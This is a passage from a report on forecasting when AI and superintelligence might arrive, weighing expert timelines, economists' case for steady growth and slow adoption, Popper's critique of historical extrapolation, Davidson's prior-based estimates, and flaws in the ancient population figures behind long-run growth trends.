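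His co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast. In 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in about 2028, with 2025 as the most likely year. He has said that Kurzweil's computing curves first persuaded him to take such dates seriously. On 25 November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

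Both men help run a company that sells AI, but Legg published his date before Google bought DeepMind. Neither forecast is for superintelligence, so dating its arrival also requires an estimate of how long it would take to follow. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. They had no past example of that step to measure, so they had to model it.

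## The view that growth stays steady and technology spreads slowly

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and no invention in that time has changed the rate for long. Many economists therefore expect AI to make people richer at roughly the usual pace, even if the trends in computing continue. The growth economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the example of the desktop computer, which has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though its user is not 100 million times more productive.

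At 2% a year, income rises about 19-fold in 150 years. At 2.5% it would rise 40-fold, so an invention that permanently added even half a percentage point to growth would be easy to see. In 2016, Jones published growth rates by period, and the rate for 1929 to 1950 can be calculated from his other figures.

| Period | Yearly growth of US income per person | Technologies then spreading |
|---|---|---|
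| 1870–1929 | 1.8% | Electric light, telephones, cars |
| 1929–1950 | 2.4% | Electrified factories, household appliances |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | Television, jet aircraft, antibiotics |
| 1973–1995 | 1.8% | Microchips, personal computers |
| 1995–2007 | 2.1% | The internet |

Growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) says that radical new technologies did not drive this boom. The personal computer arrived during one of the periods of slowest growth. Since 2007, growth has averaged only a little over 1%, even though almost everyone now has a smartphone.

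The internet sped up economic growth for a while. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Krugman estimates that the productivity boom from information technology lasted about ten years. An extra point for ten years leaves people about 10% richer than otherwise, but it adds nothing to growth afterwards. Kurzweil had expected much more, arguing that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares that claim with later data. Growth averaged about 2% a year from 2002 to 2024.

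Electricity and computers may have contributed a lot to growth even though these figures stayed steady. Growth might have fallen well below 2% without them, in which case each great invention maintained the old rate as the gains from the previous one ran out. Someone who interprets the figures this way expects AI to do the same.

The 2% rate applies to countries already using the best available technology. Poorer countries can grow much faster by copying that technology, as China did when it grew by about 10% a year for three decades. The steady period is also short compared with the periods covered in earlier sections. Growth was close to zero for most of history, so the 2% rate is the result of a break in the trend. Jones also sees a reason why AI might differ from earlier machines, which took over physical work and a few narrow mental tasks and so made human intelligence more valuable.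 A machine that could do every mental task would not have that effect.

### Research that yields less and less

Steady growth has required a rapidly rising research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing the yearly percentage growth of a measurable quantity, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, by the number of people working to increase it. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

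Moore's law is their clearest case. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore halved roughly every ten years.

In the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, it fell by a factor of 41 while research effort rose 23-fold, so productivity growth fell by a little under half.

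*Should-Read*, a commentary by Equitable Growth, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for research productivity. Suppose a researcher always adds $1 to everyone's yearly income. That is 1% when incomes are $100 but half a percent when they are $200, so by this measure the researcher's productivity has halved, even though the researcher is as useful as before. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "harder to find", but another 2% of growth still takes much more research than it used to.

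This makes steady growth look less like a law. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, the number of researchers has to double every 13 years to compensate, and a population that is about to stop growing can't supply them indefinitely. The evidence that economists use against an explosion therefore also points to a slowdown, unless machines do some of the research, as they do in models of AI-driven growth. Progress in a particular technology can still continue while research productivity falls, as it did for decades under Moore's law because companies kept hiring more researchers.

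### How factories adopted electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. According to a history on the blog of the software company Cutover, electricity's share did not reach 75% until 1929.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine. Owners often built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short. When they first bought electric motors, they put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

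The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be built on a single storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Most owners kept their old factories until they wore out, and in the meantime engineers and managers learned how to design the new ones. The economic historian Paul David found that electrification accounted for about half of the sharp rise in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1920s.

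Semiconductors, like electricity, went through a period of slow growth before they had profound effects on productivity. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) puts the average delay for the two at 25 years. A similar delay for AI, counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, would last until the late 2040s.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people should expect AI to change society as earlier powerful technologies such as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through many human decisions.

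They separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use them, and their September 2025 guide to the essay divides this stage into the time people take to learn a tool and the time organisations and laws take to change around it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress at one doesn't remove the limits on the others. A better language model can appear within months, but making it into a dependable product takes longer, and improving the model doesn't change a hospital's liability rules. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, although better technology has long existed.

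Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Earlier software sped up the office work that was easy to automate, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other people. In law and scientific publishing, competition can use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case doesn't end any sooner.

Their strongest evidence is the gap between access to AI and its use. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, which many people cite as proof of rapid adoption, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

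The follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and it changed the war within weeks. The essay predicts no such moment for AI, because even a system that passed an agreed threshold would need complementary inventions in every industry before it changed much.

Their expectations have not changed since. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years". According to their list of essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not, and in August, citing early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

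### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT has put a number on the effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he estimates how far AI will raise total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot explain by more workers or more equipment. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

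AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. In experiments, AI reduced the labour needed for a task by an average of 27%. Since labour makes up just over half the cost of such tasks, AI saves about 14.4% of their cost. Productivity would therefore rise by 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%, over the whole decade.

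That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. By comparison, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that US output per worker has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. Output rises somewhat more than productivity because companies also invest in new equipment. O'Neill and colleagues take the middle of Acemoglu's range for the rise in output, 1.25% over ten years, which adds 0.12 points to yearly growth.

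Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. I think the inputs are more likely to be too low. The 27% is an average from two experiments with early language models, one on writing and one on customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. If companies used AI for all of the 20%, the same formula would give a gain of 2.9%, and if the savings also doubled, it would give 5.8%. The formula also counts only savings on work people already do, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. It is a reasonable way to estimate the value of 2023's chatbots, but it doesn't forecast how good AI will become.

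The forecasts in this table differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. O'Neill and colleagues added the Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs estimates to a world growth trend of 2.07% a year. The three scenarios, which extend to 2030, come from Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher.

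| Forecast | Yearly growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Anthropic, modest scenario | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 5 years |
| Aschenbrenner, from 2028 | 30% | 2.6 years |

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and unemployment reaches 12%. The Bennett School of Public Policy objects that such studies estimate how much more people could produce but rarely address what the extra output would be for, even though growth also depends on demand for that output.

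### Adoption and output so far

People have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025 that 55% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. At a similar stage, about 20% had used a personal computer and 30% the internet. This is evidence against any claim that technology spreads slowly at every stage. But workers used AI for only about 6% of their hours, the kind of gap between access and use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

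The three economists calculated from workers' reported time savings that AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That would be about twice Acemoglu's figure for ten years, though the two figures use different measures of productivity. Workers may also misjudge the time they save. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

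The AI industry is growing extremely fast, but this barely shows in national output. According to the newsletter Import AI, economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the US AI economy was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US output. They also estimate that it was growing by 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, which means counting a better or cheaper model as more output.

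Such growth need not make AI a large part of the economy. If the price of something halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same amount as before. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, points out that computing has stayed close to this balance for decades, so its share of the economy has remained roughly constant while computers became vastly more powerful. If demand for AI responds more strongly to price than this, AI's share of the economy will grow. If it responds less strongly, the share will shrink and companies will lose most of the money they have spent on data centres. Quiggin considers the second outcome slightly more plausible at present but says nobody can tell.

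In the same post, Quiggin reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He had waited six weeks for the book to reach Australia by sea, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited, though he could have downloaded many other books in minutes. Progress can be very fast in one field while another hardly changes.

AI is now advancing fastest in mathematics and software. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and then an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely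 used software.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who expected AI to stop improving, but much less of one for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's view of their thesis. A computer can check a proof without waiting for customers, regulators or new buildings. This defence is consistent with what they wrote, but it means that only slow-moving evidence, such as output and employment figures, could show that they are wrong about the economy.

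### Superintelligence in a slow economy

This report defines superintelligence only by what an AI can do, so a company could build it while the economy was still growing by 2% a year, just as factory owners could buy excellent electric motors decades before most of them rebuilt their factories. Steady growth and slow adoption are good reasons to doubt a forecast of 30% growth by 2028, but much weaker reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive by then.

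Narayanan and Kapoor do make some claims about what AI will be able to do. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits forecasting so much that extra computation helps little, unlike in chess. If AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters, that would be evidence against their view of AI's limits, whatever happened to the economy.

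Slow adoption could still delay superintelligence by reducing funding. AI companies pay for ever larger training runs with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. If most businesses take decades to find good uses for AI, investors may stop funding these companies before then. This is the most direct argument from the economists' evidence to a later date, and it depends on how patient investors are.

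AI companies face few of the obstacles that slowed electrification. Their employees already know how AI systems work and can use a new model as soon as it exists, often before anyone else. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that AI adoption may be very fast in the small part of the economy that matters most for when superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and a better design can't remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

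Even if the economy changes slowly, people may not have time to prepare for dangerous AI systems. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that output depends on many tasks that all have to go well. The tasks AI can't do therefore limit its benefits, but someone who wants to cause damage only has to make one task fail. An AI with superhuman software skills could help a criminal attack the financial system long before most companies had worked out how to use that AI.

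## The view that long history cannot date superintelligence

Economists who expect growth to stay near 2% are also extrapolating, but from a flatter curve. Some critics reject all such extrapolation because they think no one can use human history, however well measured, to predict when something unprecedented will happen.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against forecasting from history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history develops by fixed laws towards a definite end, and his main target was Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought historicists confused trends with laws. A scientific law is general and conditional: whenever X happens, Y follows. A trend is a fact about particular times and places. It can stop or reverse if its cause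 goes away, so it needs explaining before anyone can base a forecast on it.

World population is a very clear example of Popper's point, since its long acceleration ended once richer families began having fewer children.

Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, changes very little and keeps repeating the same motions, none of which is true of human society. Unlike predictions of eclipses, forecasts about society can also affect the outcome by changing what people do. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first, which makes AGI more likely.

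Popper also stressed that humanity has only one history. In a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, he says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Kremer's regions, which the rising sea cut off from one another, provide a few separate histories to compare. But none had industrialised by 1500, so they can't show what follows industrialisation.

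His other argument, as Mises Wire sets it out, is that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, no rational method can predict that growth, and so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. For example, someone who could have said in 1900 exactly what the theory of relativity would state would already have had the theory.

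Even if nobody can foresee the content of a discovery, the pace of progress may still be predictable. Chip makers forecast the number of transistors on future chips for decades without knowing exactly how they would make them. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. The paper's example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody knew how to estimate when a proof would come. It criticises forecasters who argue from Moore's law straight to AI without showing that AI needs only grind.

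The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 complicates this distinction. If AI can supply insights, companies may be able to get more of them by buying more computing power. But nobody knows how many insights superintelligence would need.

Armstrong and Sotala also suggest a way to find out what a trend depends on, which partly meets Popper's demand. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. Hanson's pattern of growth modes is less robust. If the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism depended on the luck of Martin Luther's career, then the date of the industrial revolution was also a matter of luck, and no regular pattern of growth modes could have fixed it. Anyone who relies on Hanson's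 pattern has to reject this story and many others like it, though the exercise doesn't establish that the story is true.

### Snooks on Kurzweil

The systems theorist Graeme Snooks applied Popper's charge to Kurzweil in a 2020 book chapter, *Is Singularity a Scientific Concept, or the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism?* Kurzweil's own claims make the charge easy to apply. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny", and he extends his law of accelerating returns from the big bang to a future in which intelligence fills the universe. Snooks also argues that Kurzweil's models can't support his conclusions.

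But Snooks has a long-run curve of his own. According to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book, Snooks finds that history's true "megatrend" is exponential rather than hyperbolic. His curve gives no date for a singularity, but Popper's objection still applies because it is a single trend that is supposed to run through all of history.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and "prophecy". Technological predictions are conditional, like an engineer's statement that a bridge will fall if it carries too much weight. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is of this kind. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is closer to prophecy, unless he can show that the conditions for it will hold.

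### Fisher and Severini's camps

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Each view has a weak and a strong form.

| Camp | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is likely (Bostrom) | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) |
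| Skeptics | Long-run forecasting is legitimate, but these forecasts are wrong (Modis, Snooks) | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead, or intelligence can't exist outside biology (Boden, Searle) |

Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was surer of the singularity than of the technical steps that would lead to it. Bostrom made his argument conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, doubted the value of such long-range thinking. Fisher and Severini consider Acemoglu's position close to hers because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

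The critics object to S-curves as much as to exponentials. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. An S-curve is at least a sensible choice for internet use, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling for human progress.

Fisher and Severini think scientific proof can't settle three questions that divide the camps. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it. The second is how long a period forecasters should consider. The third is how quickly innovations will come compared with the bottlenecks that hold up progress. If innovations come faster, they would lead to a singularity. If they keep pace, growth would be steady, and if they fall behind, progress would stagnate.

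Evidence bears on all three points more than Fisher and Severini allow. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like someone who understands Chinese without understanding anything. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't limit what a program can do, which is what matters for superintelligence. Forecasters can compare the accuracy of ten-year and thirty-year forecasts, though they have to wait a long time for the results. Bottlenecks and innovations can't be measured in a common unit, but Fisher and Severini cite the fall in research productivity, which is evidence about whether bottlenecks are outweighing innovations.

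They also set transformationalists too high a standard. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that history works in much the same way over the long term and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But AI could overtake people through steady progress without acceleration, and a forecast based on METR's time horizons only needs a recent trend to last a few more years, regardless of what happened in the distant past.

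### Bostrom's surveys

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini reply that singularity thinking was widespread among AI researchers at the time, so the surveys probably repeated the same ideas in a more respectable form.

In the more recent survey, 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who reported the results, acknowledged that people who took AGI seriously were more likely to reply.

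Fisher and Severini's objection doesn't show how the survey respondents chose their dates. Kurzweil's curves influenced Shane Legg, but Fisher and Severini don't measure how common such influence was. An expert who got an idea from Kurzweil may since have found better reasons for it. The objection is a good reason not to count surveys and computing curves as two independent pieces of evidence, but it doesn't show that the survey dates are wrong.

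### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested how well people date AI by examining past predictions. Researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. AI Impacts points out that many individual predictions must therefore be wrong, though together they could still be informative.

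Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts did no better than anyone else, but their comparison came from a misread spreadsheet. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each forecaster reached a date, with "expert authority" as one of the categories. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Schmidhuber therefore each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

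| Forecasters | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, which supports Fisher and Severini's worry about who answers surveys. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

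The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction, except among the "others", and also appears in the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012. Such a date is close enough to make the subject seem important and distant enough that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. A more innocent explanation is that people who expect AI in two hundred years have little reason to publish a prediction. Recent forecasts on Metaculus depart from this pattern, with an expected wait of well under ten years.

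Another suspicion is that forecasters expect AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is slightly more than the 17% or so expected if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, so the data give the theory little support.

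A better reason to distrust these dates is that experts predict well when they soon learn whether they were right, and people forecasting human-level AI almost never do. In such cases simple formulas often beat expert judgement, even formulas that use only the experts' own criteria. Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh later studied five famous claims about AI and also concluded that models were better than expert judgement. The poor record of experts is therefore a reason to use a simple model as well as a reason for doubt.

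### Acting without a date

In *Googling the Future*, Horner argues that "profound scepticism" is the only rational response to futurism, because better techniques and evidence won't solve all the problems of forecasting. But people who refuse to forecast still have to make decisions. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 2%. A government that turns it down to save money is therefore betting that the chance is lower.

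Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence but accepts this point. He knows of no decisive argument that superintelligence isn't imminent, so he thinks sceptics must allow that they could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. A critic can still reject every trend as unreliable, but then needs to get a rough probability from somewhere else.

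### A forecast that needs no trend

One way to get a probability is to take an outside view, forecasting from how similar cases went without modelling how AI works. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, did this for AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as one attempt to build AGI.

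He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies, absurdly, that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

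Davidson therefore replaced the starting chance of 1/2 with a much lower one, 1/N. In the simplest version of his method, after n years of failure

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

The chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and the year after that it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, so

chance of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

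With a starting chance of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the result is 16/379, or 4.2%. The last column repeats the calculation with 70 failures and 10 years to go.

| Starting chance per year | Chance for 2021 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.88% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
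| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred a starting chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, and chose 1/300 if he had to pick one number. The chance by 2036 varies sixfold across that range. He based the range on several kinds of comparison, all of which he considered weak. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, though this list leaves out the failures. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year.

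When the starting chance is low, decades of failure hardly change it. A chance of 1/300 falls to 1/364 after 64 failures, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 therefore needs a reason beyond researchers' failure since 1956, such as a belief that the task was always likely to take many centuries.

How far the chance falls also depends on how confident the forecaster is in the starting chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a starting chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 if the forecaster has little confidence in it, but only to 1/110 if the forecaster is confident in it.

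A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong called the method useless because a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that nobody has to believe in literal trials. The same formula describes a spread of beliefs about how long the whole task will take, with a long tail for the possibility that it takes centuries. This answers the objection about trials, but the forecaster still has to choose the spread.

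Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each 1% increase in total research counts as a trial, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system counts as one. Both are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly, so these versions do depend on trends. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

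A serious weakness of the calendar version is that it can lower the probability of AGI even while AI is improving rapidly, as the last column of the table shows. Between 2020 and 2026, AI went from making mistakes in simple arithmetic to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. The method counts those years as six more failures, so with a starting chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson acknowledged that he had left out evidence about how close AGI is and how fast AI is improving, and he meant his figures as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence. To do so, a forecaster has to decide how much a few years of rapid progress should count, which again means judging how far to trust a trend.

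## Do the ancient figures show acceleration, and was it smooth?

The longest trends rely on population estimates for thousands of years with almost no censuses. China and Rome took censuses in ancient times, but most countries held their first in the nineteenth century. Growth is clearly far faster now than in the Stone Age. The dispute is over whether it sped up gradually during the thousands of years between the first farms and the first factories. If it did, the industrial revolution continued an old trend, as Kremer and Roodman suppose. If growth stayed roughly steady until about 1700 and then jumped, their hyperbola is a single curve drawn through separate eras that had different causes, as Hanson's view implies.

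### One book behind most of the figures

Most of the early population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, traces how later writers reused the book. Kremer took most of his figures for 10,000 BC to 1920 from it, DeLong built his output series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson fitted his growth modes to DeLong's output series. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied on the atlas for most of his figures before 1500. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, also name it as a main source for HYDE, a widely used database of past population and land use. Because these series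 all draw on the atlas, directly or indirectly, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

McEvedy and Jones were open about how much they had guessed. They wrote that they hadn't pulled the figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." Guinnane (2021) gives many examples of their guesswork in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. McEvedy and Jones assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. In 35% of the countries for which they give figures, the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000. Newberry reports that they based their figures for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

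The figures for England can be checked against the population that the historians Wrigley and Schofield later reconstructed from estimates of births, deaths and migration. The table compares yearly growth rates for England and Wales.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

Even for England, one of the best-documented countries, the atlas shows steadily slowing growth when the population actually stagnated and then recovered. Errors of this size hardly matter for a rough population count, but they ruin any estimate of how growth was changing.

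The output figures require further guesswork. DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship that, as Hanson explains, seems to hold from about 1850 to 1950. If the atlas overstates population growth in some century, DeLong's series will overstate both population and income, so it can't independently confirm an acceleration in population.

HYDE's compilers publish margins of error, which they based partly on their own judgement. The table applies them to Kremer's figures.

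| Year | Kremer's population (millions) | HYDE's margin | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 95% | 0.2–8 |
| 1 | 170 | 75% | 43–298 |
| 1700 | 610 | 25% | 458–763 |
| 1800 | 900 | 10% | 810–990 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 5% | 1,544–1,706 |

HYDE also has a second set of margins, twice as wide.

### The missing hundred million

Guinnane's most serious charge is that the compilers built an assumed pattern into their figures, which later researchers reported as a finding. McEvedy and Jones apparently believed that population had grown at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They put the population in year 1 about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, and defended this by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected.

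That choice produces much of the early acceleration in Kremer's data. With 170 million people in year 1, growth averages 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years and 0.073% from then until 1600. If the population in year 1 was instead the same as in 1000, about 265 million, the two rates are 0.042% and 0.045%. They are equal at 277 million, which is still within HYDE's narrower range. We therefore can't tell from the ancient figures whether growth sped up between early farming and 1600, but no plausible error could remove the acceleration after 1700.

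Random errors alone would probably not create a false acceleration. If someone overestimates the population in a given year, growth after that year looks too slow, so large populations appear to go with slow growth, the opposite of what the hyperbola predicts. Errors that follow a pattern could create one, and Guinnane shows that the atlas has those too. McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and large ones to the nearest million or more, so the rounding errors tend to grow with the population. They also copied growth rates from one country to its neighbours, so the figures for different countries are not all independent evidence.

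Guinnane concludes that statistical results based on the atlas are unreliable. He was criticising studies that compare countries. A world total avoids some of their problems, such as splitting one regional guess among several modern states. But the figure for year 1 is part of the world total, so his charge of circularity applies fully to Kremer and Roodman.

### Growth before industry

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested whether growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. In the strict version of the hypothesis, which he takes from Kremer, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Population grew about 42-fold between 10,000 BC and year 1 on Kremer's figures, so the growth rate should also have risen about 42-fold. If the industrial revolution was a one-off jump, the growth rate need not have risen this way in farming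 societies.

Data from the industrial era can't distinguish between these explanations, because both allow for fast modern growth. Suppose population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year. A regression on the whole period would show larger populations growing faster, even though the only change was a single jump in the growth rate.

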